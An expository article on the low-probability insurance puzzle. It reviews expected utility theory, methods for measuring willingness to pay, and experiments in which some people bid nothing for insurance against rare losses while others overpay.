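# Why people ignore small risks of disaster or overpay to insure against them

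## What is insurance against a rare disaster worth?

Insurance against a rare disaster pays out after an event that is very unlikely in any one year but very costly when it comes, such as a flood, an earthquake or an air crash. On economists' standard account, most people should be willing to pay a little more for such a policy than the losses cost on average, but in some experiments they were not. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid for cover against the same loss, which had a probability of 1 in 100. Some seemed to ignore the risk and bid nothing, while others seemed to overpay, bidding much more than the average cost. Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas (2002), in *Low-probability insurance decisions*, call this pattern the low probability insurance puzzle.

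### The fair price and the actual price

Suppose a homeowner's only asset is a house worth 240,000 euros. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood that would do 60,000 euros of damage. These figures come from an experiment with Dutch homeowners in *The impact of regret and worry on the threshold level of concern* (Robinson and Botzen, 2018), which used 240,000 euros because that was roughly the average price of a Dutch home in 2016.

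Her expected loss is the probability of the flood multiplied by the damage, or 0.001 × 60,000 = 60 euros a year. A premium of 60 euros for full cover is called the fair premium, but only in the statistical sense that premiums would equal claims over many years and many customers.

An insurer can charge something close to that because it sells many policies. A single policy on this house costs the insurer nothing in almost every year and 60,000 euros in a bad one. Princeton University's lecture notes *Demand for Insurance* (2009) explain that the cost per policy becomes more predictable as the pool grows, provided the risks are independent. With 10,000 such houses, the yearly cost per policy still averages 60 euros, with a standard deviation of about 19 euros. With a million houses, the standard deviation falls to about 2 euros. Flood risks are not independent, because one flood damages a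 whole district at once, so the insurer has to hold capital for the year in which thousands of claims arrive together.

Premiums must also cover the cost of that capital, as well as offices, claims handlers and profits. This part of the premium is called the loading, and it can be large. *Regulating Consumer Demand in Insurance Markets* (Schwarcz, 2010) cites a study of cover for repairs to home telephone lines, which cost 45 cents a month when the expected repair bill was 26 cents. The loading was 19 cents, or about 73% of the expected loss, but 57% of the households offered the cover bought it.

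### What a risk-averse person should pay

If people cared only about averages, nobody would pay a loading. The usual explanation of why they do goes back to the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. In a 1738 Latin paper, translated as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), he argued that people should value a gamble by the usefulness, or utility, of the money rather than its amount. An extra ducat matters more to a pauper than to a rich man. He proposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth.

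Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, builds on this idea. In this theory, a person weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Someone who values each extra euro less than the one before is risk-averse, meaning she prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average payoff.

For the homeowner the sum is short. Without insurance her expected utility is

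0.999 × ln(240,000) + 0.001 × ln(180,000).

With full cover at a premium P, she has 240,000 − P whether or not the flood comes, and her utility is ln(240,000 − P). This equals her expected utility without insurance when P is about 69 euros, so that is her willingness to pay, the most she would give for the policy. She should therefore accept the fair premium of 60 euros. She would pay up to 9 euros more because the flood would take a quarter of her wealth, and each euro would then matter more to her. At the fair price she would also choose to insure the whole loss, because each euro of cover costs her what it pays back on average, and it pays out when a euro is worth more to her.

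If the insurer adds a 20% loading to the fair premium and charges 72 euros, the full policy costs more than the 69 euros it is worth to her. She is right to refuse it, though she might still want partial cover. *Full Coverage for Minor, Recurrent Losses?* (2002) restates the economist Jan Mossin's 1968 proof that a risk-averse person would pay more than the fair premium for full cover but, if she can choose how much cover to buy, takes all of it only when there is no loading. At a 20% loading, the homeowner would insure about 20,000 of the 60,000 euros, for a premium of about 24 euros.

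She stops buying cover altogether when the price reaches about 1.33 times the fair rate, or 80 euros for the full policy, according to the formula in Jaspersen, Peter and Ragin's *Probability weighting and insurance demand in a unified framework* (2022). A flood would leave her with 180,000 euros instead of 240,000, so a euro would be worth a third more to her then than it is now, and she will pay at most about a third more than the fair rate for cover. At the loading on the telephone policy, her flood cover would cost about 104 euros, and she should buy none. An uninsured house is therefore weak evidence that its owner has ignored the risk of a flood, unless we also know the price she faced.

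Bernoulli had worked through a similar case. A merchant in Petersburg has goods worth 10,000 rubles coming by sea from Amsterdam, on a route where five ships in a hundred sink. His expected loss is 500 rubles, and the cheapest insurance costs 800, a price he thinks outrageous. By Bernoulli's calculation, he should buy it if his other wealth is below 5,043 rubles and refuse it if he has more. If the insurance cost 600 rubles, he should buy it if his other wealth is below 20,478. Two merchants with the same cargo and the same view of the danger can therefore both be right even if only one of them buys insurance.

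Differences in wealth and risk aversion produce differences in demand, but they do not easily explain the extremes, and they cannot explain a bid of zero. A person indifferent to risk would pay up to 60 euros for the homeowner's policy, and one who enjoyed gambling would pay less, but anyone who prefers more money to less and believes the flood could happen would pay something. A homeowner who bids zero may be treating a 1 in 1,000 chance as no chance, doubting that the insurer would pay, or expecting the government to repair the house.

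High bids are harder to rule out, because the risk of near-ruin can justify a high price. If the flood would take 228,000 of her 240,000 euros, the policy is worth about 718 euros to her under logarithmic utility, a little over three times the expected loss. A loss of a quarter of her wealth is too small to justify such a markup, and the few dollars at stake in many laboratory experiments are far smaller still.

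Assuming much stronger risk aversion can still produce a high figure for the 60,000-euro loss. Suppose the value of an extra euro is inversely proportional to the tenth power of wealth, rather than to wealth itself, as Bernoulli assumed. Her willingness to pay then rises to about 326 euros, more than five times the expected loss. But she would also turn down an even chance of losing 24,000 euros or winning any sum, even a billion, and hardly anyone is that averse to risk. Jaspersen and colleagues note more generally that explaining real insurance choices by the curve of utility alone often requires implausible risk aversion. This is why many economists add probability weighting, the idea that people give a small probability more influence than its size warrants.

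### How researchers measure willingness to pay

All of this assumes that we can measure what a policy is worth to a person. The simplest way is to ask them for a figure, which is called an open-ended bid. But people rarely have to name a price for insurance, and they may bid low if they suspect that their answers will affect what they are later charged. To help their respondents, Robinson and Botzen showed them a list of sixteen amounts from 1 euro to 60,000 euros, and an option to accept the risk and stay uninsured. Respondents then named an exact figure between the amount they had chosen and the next one up.

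A yes-or-no offer at a stated price is closer to what happens in a shop, but each answer gives only an upper or lower limit on what the policy is worth to that person. A homeowner who refuses flood insurance at 60 euros may value it at 59 or at nothing, and that difference is central to the puzzle. Researchers can vary the price from person to person and work out how many would buy at each, but they need a large sample and some very low prices to separate people who place no value on the policy from those who would buy it for less. The question format may also shift the answers. Mankai, Marchand and Le (2023), in *Valuing Insurance Against Small probability risks*, cite earlier work in which yes-or-no questions yielded higher values than open-ended ones, although the format had no robust effect across the 38 studies they pooled.

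Both methods can be purely hypothetical, as many insurance studies are. Jaspersen (2016), in *Hypothetical Surveys and Experimental Studies of Insurance Demand*, reviewed 95 articles and concluded that real money often changes what people do. In one of the experiments he describes, bids for insurance varied more when no real money was at stake. Nobody can bid less than zero, so careless answers scattered widely around 60 euros would pile up at zero and thin out at higher bids, and could be mistaken for two groups of bidders.

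A sealed-bid auction can measure what insurance is worth to people, with real money at stake. In the Vickrey version, named after the economist William Vickrey, each person bids secretly, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The economist John Kagel explains that the best strategy is to bid exactly what the thing is worth to you. Say the policy is worth 69 euros to the homeowner. If she bids 100 and the next bid is 80, she wins but pays 11 euros more than the policy is worth to her. If she bids 50 and somebody else bids 55, she misses a policy she could have bought for 55.

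The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, published in 1964, does the same without rival bidders. The homeowner states the most she would pay, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If it is no higher than her figure, she buys at that price. Otherwise, she goes without. Her figure determines whether she buys but not the price she pays, so she gains nothing by overstating or understating it.

In practice, though, the incentive can be very small. Robinson and Botzen applied the method to 624 people, each of whom answered fourteen questions, and paid out on one answer from one person at 1% of the stated amounts. Each answer had about a 1 in 8,700 chance of counting, and if it did, bidding zero for a policy worth 69 euros would have cost the respondent at most 69 cents. They found that the size of the risk people were willing to leave uninsured did not depend on whether they faced these incentives.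 The zero bids may have been sincere, or the incentives may have been too weak to matter.

The high bids may also be inflated by the range from which the experimenter draws the price. In principle this range should not affect an honest answer, but *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* (2022) reports growing evidence that it does. In an experiment described by Palma, Drichoutis and Horlick (2026) in *BDM mechanism design choice impact on valuation elicitation*, people demanded more for an object on average when the top of the range was raised, though the object's value stayed the same. Someone who sees prices listed up to 60,000 euros may well think 300 a modest premium for a risk that costs 60 on average. The range is less likely to explain bids of zero.

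### Two groups or one inconsistent person

Demand is bimodal when many people would pay nothing for insurance, many others would pay well above the expected loss, and few fall in between. The average willingness to pay doesn't show this split. Suppose ten homeowners in each of two villages bid for the 60,000-euro flood policy.

| | Village A | Village B |
|---|---|---|
| Bids in euros | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 100, 120, 160, 220 | 50, 55, 58, 60, 60, 60, 62, 62, 65, 68 |
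| Average bid | 60 | 60 |
| Buyers at 80 euros | 4 | 0 |
| Buyers at 50 euros | 4 | 10 |
| Buyers at 20 euros | 4 | 10 |

Both averages equal the fair premium, so a researcher who reported only these would conclude that people in both villages value insurance correctly, although nobody in Village A does. A subsidy that cut the price from 80 euros to 50 would insure everyone in Village B, but in Village A it would only save money for the four people who were already buying.

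The definition of "bimodal" used here concerns a split between people who face the same risk. Writers on insurance sometimes use the word differently. Schwarcz uses "bimodal demand for catastrophe insurance" to cover both homeowners who go without flood cover and travellers who pay a great deal for terrorism cover. These could be the same people. If everyone ignored floods and dreaded hijackers, each person would be inconsistent across risks, but the population would not be split on either risk.

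Telling the two apart requires several answers from each person, which Robinson and Botzen have. A quarter of their homeowners bid zero for insurance when the chance of a flood was 1 in 10,000, and 13% did so at 1 in 1,000. Much of the difference comes from 131 people who refused to insure at the lower probability but paid at the higher one, so the zero bidders are not a fixed group. Another 59 refused at every probability, even a 95% chance of losing 60,000 euros, so the smallness of the risk can't explain their refusal. They make up more than two-fifths of the zero bidders at 1 in 1,000. Of the other 982 people, 46% were inconsistent at least once, bidding more against a less likely flood than against a more likely one, though most of them did so only once.

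An average across studies can hide differences, just as an average across people can. Mankai and colleagues put average willingness to pay at 87% of the expected loss, and their study averages form two peaks, with about 71% of them below the expected loss and 14% at more than twice it. However, each study's figure is itself an average over many people, and the type of study accounts for some of the spread. The mean was 64% of the expected loss in surveys and nearly one and a half times the expected loss in experiments.

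## Which experiments found that people pay either nothing or too much?

Experiments in which people named their own price for insurance against rare losses found that some would pay nothing and others too much. The best-known earlier experiments found only that people neglected rare losses. In *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977) reported that people bought more insurance against small, fairly likely losses than against large, unlikely ones. They offered each policy at a stated price, so their results cannot show whether those who refused placed any value on it.

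### Refusing cover against rare losses

*To Insure or not to Insure?* (Theil, 2000) describes the main task, in which people imagined a row of urns, each holding 1,000 balls. They would lose points if they drew a blue ball and nothing if they drew a red one, and they could give up one point to insure against drawing blue. The first urn held one blue ball, which carried a loss of 1,000 points. The last held 250, each carrying a loss of 4 points. The expected loss was one point for every urn, so the premium was always fair, and only the probability and size of the loss changed. A longer version ranged from a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 10,000 points to an even chance of losing two.

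More participants bought insurance when the loss was more probable, although a risk-averse person should be keenest to insure against the 1,000-point loss, the least probable one. In a separate check, presenting the urns one at a time instead of together made hardly any difference.

Slovic and colleagues discussed two explanations, both contrary to standard theory. One is that utility is convex over losses, meaning that each further point lost hurts less than the one before. If the pain of a loss grows with its square root, for example, losing 1,000 points hurts about 32 times as much as paying the one-point premium. A 1 in 1,000 chance of that loss therefore carries only about 3% as much expected pain as the premium, while a 1 in 4 chance of losing 4 points carries 50%. A person like this would refuse both policies, but would be much closer to buying the second. Convexity can therefore explain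 why people liked some policies less than others, but on its own it implies that nobody should buy any of them at the fair price.

The other explanation is that each person has a threshold probability below which she does not bother to protect herself. Someone with a threshold of 1 in 500 would ignore only the first of the six urns, while someone with a threshold of 1 in 30 would ignore the first three. If thresholds vary like this, the share of buyers rises gradually as losses become more likely, even though each person switches abruptly from refusing to buying.

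The instructions may also have encouraged refusals. Participants learned that they could only lose in this game and that they should try to finish with the fewest negative points. Someone who declined insurance on the first urn had a 999 in 1,000 chance of finishing one point ahead of someone who bought it, compared with a three in four chance on the last urn. Participants who wanted the best chance of a good score, rather than the best score on average, therefore had a reason to decline every policy, especially the one covering the rarest loss.

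The researchers supplemented the urn game, in which nothing real was at stake, with a computer game about running a farm (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1977, *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior*). Over five hours, players decided for each simulated year which crops to plant, which fertilizers to use and which natural hazards to insure against. Their pay depended on what the farm earned. The results were in the same direction as the urn game's, so the lack of real stakes probably doesn't fully explain the urn game's results.

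When asked about their choices, people said they were disinclined to worry about unlikely hazards. Kunreuther and Slovic think this is understandable, since people have only a "finite reservoir of concern" and could not get on with their lives if they attended to every small threat. But the researchers also found that people saw insurance as an investment, and felt they got more for their money from a policy that was likely to pay out. This is a different reason for refusing insurance, since a person could take a 1 in 1,000 risk seriously and still dislike paying for a policy that will almost certainly return nothing. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, cite the popularity of policies with low deductibles, which pay out on small losses, as evidence that people also think this way outside the laboratory.

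Later researchers had trouble reproducing the result. Theil gave 118 students in Vienna the same six probabilities, but replaced the points with sums of money and the urns with the average number of losses per thousand. The premium again equalled the expected loss.

| Chance of loss | Loss in the urn game, in points | Loss in Theil's version, in money | Share buying in Theil's version |
|---|---|---|---|
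| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 59.8% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 200 | 20,000 | 59.0% |
| 10 in 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 57.3% |
| 50 in 1,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 41.9% |
| 100 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 250 in 1,000 | 4 | 400 | 28.2% |

His students were about twice as likely to insure against the rarest loss as against the most common one, and the pattern was similar when he set the premium above or below the fair level. He then pooled their answers with those of 109 of the 1977 participants and 264 people from a 1994 study by Loubergé and Outreville. Purchases varied with the format of the losses and probabilities, and he concluded that the preference for insuring small, likely losses was an artefact of the design.

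That goes further than the comparison supports. Only the 1977 participants saw points, and only Theil's own students saw losses per thousand, so the studies that differed in format also differed in place, year and instructions. His experiment does show that people don't always neglect rare losses. But like the urn game, it cannot show how much more than the price the buyers would have paid.

### Bids for a one-in-a-hundred loss

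McClelland and colleagues had people bid real money for insurance in a Vickrey auction. In their first experiment, the loss was always $4 and its probability ranged from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where the expected loss was 4 cents. At that probability, some people bid nothing and others bid far more than 4 cents.

The second experiment made it less plausible that people bid this way because the stakes were small. When the expected loss was 4 cents, one person might have decided it was not worth thinking about, and another who offered a quarter without much thought would have bid six times the expected loss. The second experiment kept the probability at 1% but raised the loss to $40, so the expected loss was 40 cents. The bids split in a similar way, and the split lasted through 50 rounds.

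McClelland, Schulze and colleagues gave an earlier, more detailed account of this research in *Risk Communication for Superfund Sites* (1987), a draft report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. They wanted to know why people living near hazardous waste sites were so worried about risks that scientists considered tiny. They suspected that better explanations would not help, so they set up a case in which nobody could misunderstand the risk. They showed participants red and white poker chips, told them repeatedly how many there were of each colour, and put the chips in a bag. Anyone without insurance lost a fixed sum if a red chip came out. The 1987 report describes runs of more than 100 draws, while the 1993 paper has 50 rounds, so the report's figures may come from different sessions.

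When the chance of a red chip was as high as 4 in 10, people paid about the expected loss for insurance. Below 1 in 10, their bids began to split between zero and more than the expected loss. With one red chip among 99 white ones and $40 at stake, the most common bid was $1.00, two and a half times the expected loss, and the second most common was zero. Some bids were much larger than a dollar.

Most participants either bought insurance for around $1.00 on every draw or bid zero and went without. The two peaks in the bids therefore seem to come mostly from differences between people, rather than from each person bidding a dollar in one round and nothing in the next.

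Over 100 draws, the buyers spent about $100 to avoid an average loss of $40, and those who usually bought insurance often went broke. According to McClelland and colleagues, they thought they were playing it safe, and left "bewildered, realizing they had done something wrong, but not knowing what". Never insuring would have been worse than paying a dollar every time only if the red chip came out at least three times, which has about an 8% chance of happening in 100 draws.

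McClelland and colleagues say ordinary risk aversion played no role in their experiments, which would rule it out as an explanation for the dollar bids. For a person with $10,000 and Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, insurance against a 1% chance of losing $40 is worth 40.1 cents, barely more than the expected loss. If participants thought only about the money in front of them, risk aversion would matter more. Someone who treated $50 as her entire wealth would pay about 80 cents, close to a dollar. But she would pay only 4.2 cents to insure against a 1% chance of losing $4, and some people in the first experiment bid much more than that.

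Fifty rounds also provide less experience than they seem to. At a probability of 1%, there is a 60% chance that 50 draws will produce no red chip, so a participant who bid zero would usually have seen no reason to regret it. Those who kept buying insurance had more to learn from, since they could see how much they were spending on premiums, yet many continued.

The draws affected the bids, even though everyone knew what was in the bag and had been able to count the chips. Bids drifted down during long runs of white chips and up after a red one. This is the opposite of the gambler's fallacy, in which a person who has seen many white chips thinks a red one is due. Participants behaved more as if they were estimating an unknown risk from recent events, although the true risk never changed.

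McClelland and colleagues concluded from the buyers' losses that ignoring a small risk is a better strategy than overestimating it, and that officials in similar situations should encourage people to dismiss such risks. Kunreuther and Slovic had recommended almost the reverse for floods and earthquakes, urging insurers and officials to arouse concern. Both recommendations can be right. Losing $40 now and then is bearable, so paying $1.00 for cover worth 40 cents is mostly a waste. A family that loses its house may never recover, so the average cost of going without insurance is a poor guide to what it should do.

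### Are there really two peaks?

The 1987 report's summary supports the claim of two groups with a chart of the $40 bids, but gives no statistical test for the peaks. Such a test would measure how far the bids depart from the closest single-peaked distribution, then estimate how often a sample of the same size would depart that far by chance.

The chart makes the split look cleaner than it might otherwise. Its horizontal axis shows each bid as a multiple of the expected loss, on a logarithmic scale so that the very large bids fit. A logarithmic scale has no zero, so the zero bids have their own category, and any set of bids with a fair number of zeros would produce a separate bar at the left. Toward the right, each step along the axis covers a wider range of money than the last, which groups scattered high bids into taller bars.

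Round numbers may also have affected the bids. Some of the people who bid $1.00 may have wanted to pay "a bit" for safety and chosen a dollar because it is easier to name than 40 cents. This would exaggerate the height of the upper peak, but it would not explain why so many people bid so far above the expected loss, when a quarter or a half-dollar was just as convenient and closer to it.

The persistence of the split across rounds is better evidence that it is real than its shape in any one round. Careless answers should become less common as people repeat a task for money, and a chance gap between two clusters of bids should fill in over time, but neither seems to have happened. The zero bids are also hard to dismiss as a product of how the bids were charted, since zero was the second most common bid. It is still unclear whether the people who bid more than zero formed a distinct group around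 a dollar or were spread over a wide range with a long tail.

McClelland and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They asked residents near a waste site in Monterey Park, California, how large they thought the health risk was, and charted the answers on a logarithmic scale with a separate category for zero. The answers again formed two peaks, one of people who saw little or no risk and another of people whose estimates were high. The researchers call the resemblance "striking", but the survey measured what people believed rather than what they would pay. The risk from the site was also open to dispute, unlike the odds with the bag of chips. The residents may have been divided because they trusted different sources, and the researchers concede that the worried group might one day turn out to be correct.

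The results of the bidding experiment are also hard to reconcile with those of the urn game. Anyone willing to pay two and a half times the expected loss would have accepted a policy at the fair price, yet Slovic's participants tended to refuse such policies when the loss was rare. So most of them cannot have been overpayers of the kind that McClelland and colleagues found. The urn game included rarer losses, down to 1 in 10,000, and its points were worth nothing. Either difference could have made people readier to take the risk.

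### Large stakes and unknown probabilities

Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, ran an experiment on theft and fire insurance with large amounts of real money at stake and very small probabilities of loss. Many participants wanted to pay nothing, while many others were willing to pay surprisingly large amounts. This suggests that small stakes alone don't explain why people bid zero.

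Even when the stakes are high, however, a zero bid may cost the bidder little. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 1,000 euros has an expected loss of 10 cents. A sensible person who could easily absorb the loss might round that down and bid nothing, but she would not bid a large sum. With very small probabilities, high bids are therefore stronger evidence of a mistake than zero bids, provided the loss would not ruin the bidder.

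Schade and colleagues told participants the exact probability in some cases and left it ambiguous in others. Some participants in each condition bid zero, but fewer did so when the probability was ambiguous, and those who paid something offered more on average. The higher average does not follow from the drop in zero bids, because people who would otherwise have bid zero could have made small bids and lowered the average among payers.

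Schade and colleagues found that bids were much more strongly connected with worry than with people's own estimates of the probability. They compared elasticities, which measure the percentage change in willingness to pay that goes with a 1% change in worry or in estimated probability. The result is evidence against the idea that people simply assumed the worst about a risk nobody had specified, because then their estimates should account for their bids.

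They also raised the ambiguous probability by a factor of 1,000, which had almost no effect on willingness to pay. For the Dutch homeowner's 60,000-euro flood, an increase from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 would raise the fair premium from 6 cents to 60 euros. Participants didn't know the exact probabilities, so the result is less damning than it would be if they had seen both numbers. Still, even a rough sense of the risk should have moved their bids after a thousandfold change.

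The 2002 paper by Schade and colleagues, which appears to be an earlier report of the same experiment, compared the people who paid nothing with those who paid far too much. The two groups differed in how concerned they were about the loss, but not in how probable they thought it was. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the threshold explanation, in which people pay nothing because they judge the probability to be lower than others do. But people may still agree about the probability and have different thresholds above which they start to worry.

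The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a person who has decided to pay a lot for insurance may describe herself as worried to make sense of her decision. The comparison also doesn't test whether bids cluster around two peaks, because a researcher can sort any set of bids into zeros and high bids and look for differences between the bidders, even if plenty of others bid something in between. The experiment does show that both extremes were common with large stakes, and that concern helps predict which extreme a person will choose.

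People may not respond to probabilities even when they are told them exactly. Ozdemir and Morone (2012), in *Black Swan Protection*, had 96 students in Jena, Germany, earn between 200 and 500 units of experimental money and then insure it. Half of the students stated the most they would pay for insurance under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, in which a random draw sets the price. They faced a 1% or 0.5% chance of losing either everything they had earned or half of it.

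The students bid far more than the expected loss, and their bids depended on how much they could lose but very little on how likely they were to lose it. Those who had earned 500 units offered an average of 179 to insure all of it against a 1% risk, when the expected loss was 5. They offered 194 when the risk was 0.5% and the expected loss was 2.5. Across all 48 bidders, halving the probability lowered the average bid only from 136 to 131 units, whereas halving the loss at a 1% risk lowered it to 106.

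Some of this may be because the random price could be anything from zero to the student's entire earnings. The units were also worth little to most students. Three students, picked at random, received one euro per unit. The rest received 2 cents per unit, so 500 units were worth 10 euros to them.

Overpayment on this scale doesn't imply that a second group paid nothing. Ozdemir and Morone report averages and standard deviations of about the same size, which could mean two clusters of bids or one cluster with a long tail. The other 48 students could take or leave insurance priced at the expected loss, and 79% took it when they faced a 1% chance of losing everything. Anyone who thought the insurance worthless would have refused it, so if the two halves of the sample were alike, at most about a fifth of the students placed no value on it.

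## Why do other experiments find no such split?

Most experiments that seem to contradict the split offered people insurance at a stated price and counted how many accepted. Such a count can hide two groups. The main exception is the experiment by Ozdemir and Morone, in which people named their own price and all bid more than the expected loss.

### Orderly answers to yes-or-no offers

Ganderton, Brookshire and colleagues (2000), in *Buying Insurance for Disaster-Type Risks*, offered people insurance at various prices against losses that varied in size and probability. People were more likely to buy when the loss was more probable, when it was larger and when the insurance was cheaper. This held even for rare losses, where people's choices usually depart from expected utility theory. The researchers also estimated willingness to pay and did not see the two peaks that others had found.

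The first of these results conflicts with earlier work less than it seems to. In the 1977 urn game, the loss shrank as it became more probable, so the expected loss stayed the same. If only the probability rises, the expected loss rises too, and the same policy becomes a better bargain. A group can also respond sensibly on average while some of its members ignore the risk. If 30% of people never buy and the other 70% react to probability and price in line with the theory, the group's purchases still move in the right direction, but less strongly.

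The missing peaks are harder to interpret. Ganderton and colleagues adapted a method of the economist Trudy Cameron to infer what people would pay from their acceptances and refusals. In its usual form, the researcher assumes that people's valuations follow a bell-shaped curve around a predicted value, then finds the curve that best fits their answers. Because this curve has only one peak, the method can easily fail to show two separate groups.

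Suppose that 30% of homeowners place no value on the 60,000-euro flood policy, whose fair premium is 60 euros. The other 70% would pay between 100 and 140 euros, and half of them would pay at least 120. A researcher who offers the policy at two prices will find that 70% of homeowners accept it at 60 euros and 35% at 120. The logistic distribution, a common choice of bell-shaped curve, fits both figures exactly if its peak is at about 95 euros, although no homeowner in this example values the policy at that amount. It also implies that 91% would buy the policy for one euro, when the true figure is 70%, and the researcher could discover this error only by offering the policy at a very low price.

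Offers priced well above the fair premium matter too, because someone who accepts at the fair premium might have been willing to pay 61 euros or 600. If 30% of people refused the flood policy at 6 euros and 60% accepted it at 120, only the remaining 10% could have a maximum price between those two amounts.

Some people do seem to value insurance at an amount between nothing and many times the expected loss. Theil's students in Vienna bought less insurance when he raised the premium above the fair level, and Ganderton and colleagues also found that a lower price attracted buyers. Modest changes in price would make no difference if everyone were at one of the two extremes.

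### More insurance against rarer losses

In an experiment published in 2009, three economists repeated the urn game's central comparison with real money and got the opposite result. Participants first took a quiz of 15 multiple-choice questions, including one about who hosted *American Idol*. They earned $60 for at least eight correct answers and $30 for fewer. Only one person scored lower than eight, and the researchers left that person out of the analysis.

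The participants then made 18 decisions about insuring this money. Each involved a basket of orange and white balls, a loss if an orange ball was drawn, and a premium. They saw the decisions one at a time and in different orders. At the end, a numbered ball determined which decision counted, and the experimenter filled a bucket with that decision's mixture of balls and drew one in front of them. The researchers had also prepared a hypothetical rerun of the urn game, which kept the old instruction to finish with the fewest negative points. The real-money experiment left out that instruction, which removed one reason to gamble on the rarest losses.

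When the expected loss and the loading were the same, people bought more insurance against less probable losses than against more probable ones. The researchers concluded that if households do underinsure against catastrophes, low probability alone cannot be the reason.

Their result is strong evidence against the idea that people in general neglect rare losses. But it compares one risk with another, whereas the split is between people who face the same risk, and a study could easily find that result even if the split exists. Suppose that 35% of people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 in 100 loss and the other 65% would pay two and a half times the expected loss. Suppose also that everyone would pay roughly the expected loss to insure against an even chance of a smaller loss, half of them slightly more and half slightly less. If the premium equalled the expected loss, 65% would insure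 against the rare loss and only 50% against the common one, even though 35% ignored the rare loss completely.

McClelland and colleagues observed something close to this in their auctions, where bids were near the expected loss at higher probabilities and split only at 1 in 100. If they had offered insurance at the fair price instead of holding an auction, they might well have reported that people were keen to insure against rare losses.

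The older questionnaires support the same conclusion as the quiz experiment, though less consistently. Theil reports that Hershey and Schoemaker replaced the urn game's points with money in 1980 and got markedly different results. Loubergé and Outreville suspected that the order of the questions had caused the difference, so they gave students the same questions in two versions. When the questions came one at a time in mixed order, students preferred to insure against rare, large losses. When the questions appeared together, from the least probable loss to the most probable, between 40% and 60% bought insurance against each loss and no preference emerged. But students who knew some economics of risk favoured insuring against the rare losses in both versions.

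Theil's own students saw the questions together and still preferred to insure against the rare losses. He therefore doubted that grouping mattered, and when he pooled the studies he found almost no correlation between grouping and the decision to buy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 1977 participants also saw grouped questions but had the opposite preference, so a real effect of grouping could have cancelled out. He found modest correlations between the decision to buy and the format of the losses and of the probabilities. For the rarest loss, each was a little over 0.2, on a scale where 1 would mean that the format determined every decision.

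Outside the laboratory, Feng, Du and Hennessy (2019) found low demand even where losses were common. They asked American corn and soybean farmers by mail what they would pay for crop insurance. The median farmer would pay no more than the fair premium minus the current subsidy, which covers at least half of most premiums. Farmers offered an especially small share of the fair premium when the risk of a loss was high. A general reluctance to pay for insurance could therefore cause many refusals that have nothing to do with how small the risk is.

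### An experiment with no zero bids

Ozdemir and Morone randomly assigned half of their 96 students to name a price for insurance and the other half to accept or refuse it at the fair premium. All the students then said how probable a loss would have to be before they would insure against it.

| Possible loss | Chance of loss | Average bid, in units | Share buying at the fair premium | Average stated minimum probability |
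|---|---|---|---|---|
| All earnings | 1% | 136 | 79% | 9% |
| All earnings | 0.5% | 131 | 71% | 3.7% |
| Half of earnings | 1% | 106 | 79% | 5.5% |
| Half of earnings | 0.5% | 103 | 63% | 4.5% |

Ozdemir and Morone divided each person's bids by the expected loss and report that the ratio was above one for every bidder. If everyone overpays, there is no lower peak, so this is the clearest conflict with the auctions. It also conflicts with the other half of the same experiment, where everyone should have accepted insurance at the fair premium if they valued it at more than that. But 10 of the 48 students refused it when they faced a 1% chance of losing everything, and 18 refused it in the last of the four cases.

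Students were randomly assigned to name a price, so the difference probably comes from the question they were asked. Ozdemir and Morone think it is a case of preference reversal, in which people attend to the probabilities when they choose between options and to the sums of money when they price them. In their experiment, halving the possible loss mainly lowered bids, while halving its probability mainly reduced purchases.

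Part of that contrast would appear even without a reversal. Halving the loss also halved the fair premium, so students had little reason to change their decision about buying insurance, while bidders had good reason to lower their bids. Standard theory therefore predicts the small effect of the loss on purchases. The effect of probability is more informative, because halving the probability also halved the premium, yet fewer students bought insurance.

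Either way, the result makes it harder to dismiss the zero bids in other experiments as a product of open-ended questions. In Jena, people bid high when asked the open-ended question, and there was no sign of a group that ignored the risk. The refusals came when people were given yes-or-no offers.

The last column of the table bears on the idea that people ignore risks below some threshold probability. Ozdemir and Morone conclude that most people have no specific threshold, but their experiment leaves that question open. It shows that asking people for their threshold does not work well. Students who had just bid many times the expected loss to insure against a 1% risk cannot really have needed a 9% risk before they would consider insurance. The researchers themselves found the answers too high to interpret, and the answers did not predict who bought insurance or how much anyone bid. The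 average is also a poor guide, since it would be about 9% if five students in six had said 1% and the sixth 50%.

### Money, stakes and carelessness

Whether an experiment used real money does not explain why some found a split and others did not. When losses were imaginary, people neglected rare risks in the urn game but favoured insuring against them in Theil's questionnaire. With real money at stake, McClelland's and Schade's teams recorded many zero bids, but Ozdemir and Morone recorded none.

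Incentives may still affect the size of the high bids. Mankai and colleagues pooled studies and found no robust effect of incentives on average willingness to pay. But among people who bid more than zero, average bids were about two-thirds lower in studies that gave people a reason to answer truthfully than in otherwise similar studies. If this is right, hypothetical questions exaggerate the upper peak. The estimate is fragile because it comes from a model with more than twenty explanatory factors fitted to 65 averages.

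The size of the sums may matter more than the chance of receiving them. In experiments with more than 3,800 people, researchers compared participants' stated valuations with the true value of a dollar. The valuations were about as accurate when the reward was hypothetical as when it was real, but more accurate when the stated reward was larger.

Small stakes are nevertheless a poor explanation for the zero bids, which were also common when Schade and colleagues put large sums at stake. In Jena, even the largest expected loss was worth only 10 cents to most students. If people bid zero because a risk is too small to think about, we would expect zero bids from those students, but none of them bid zero.

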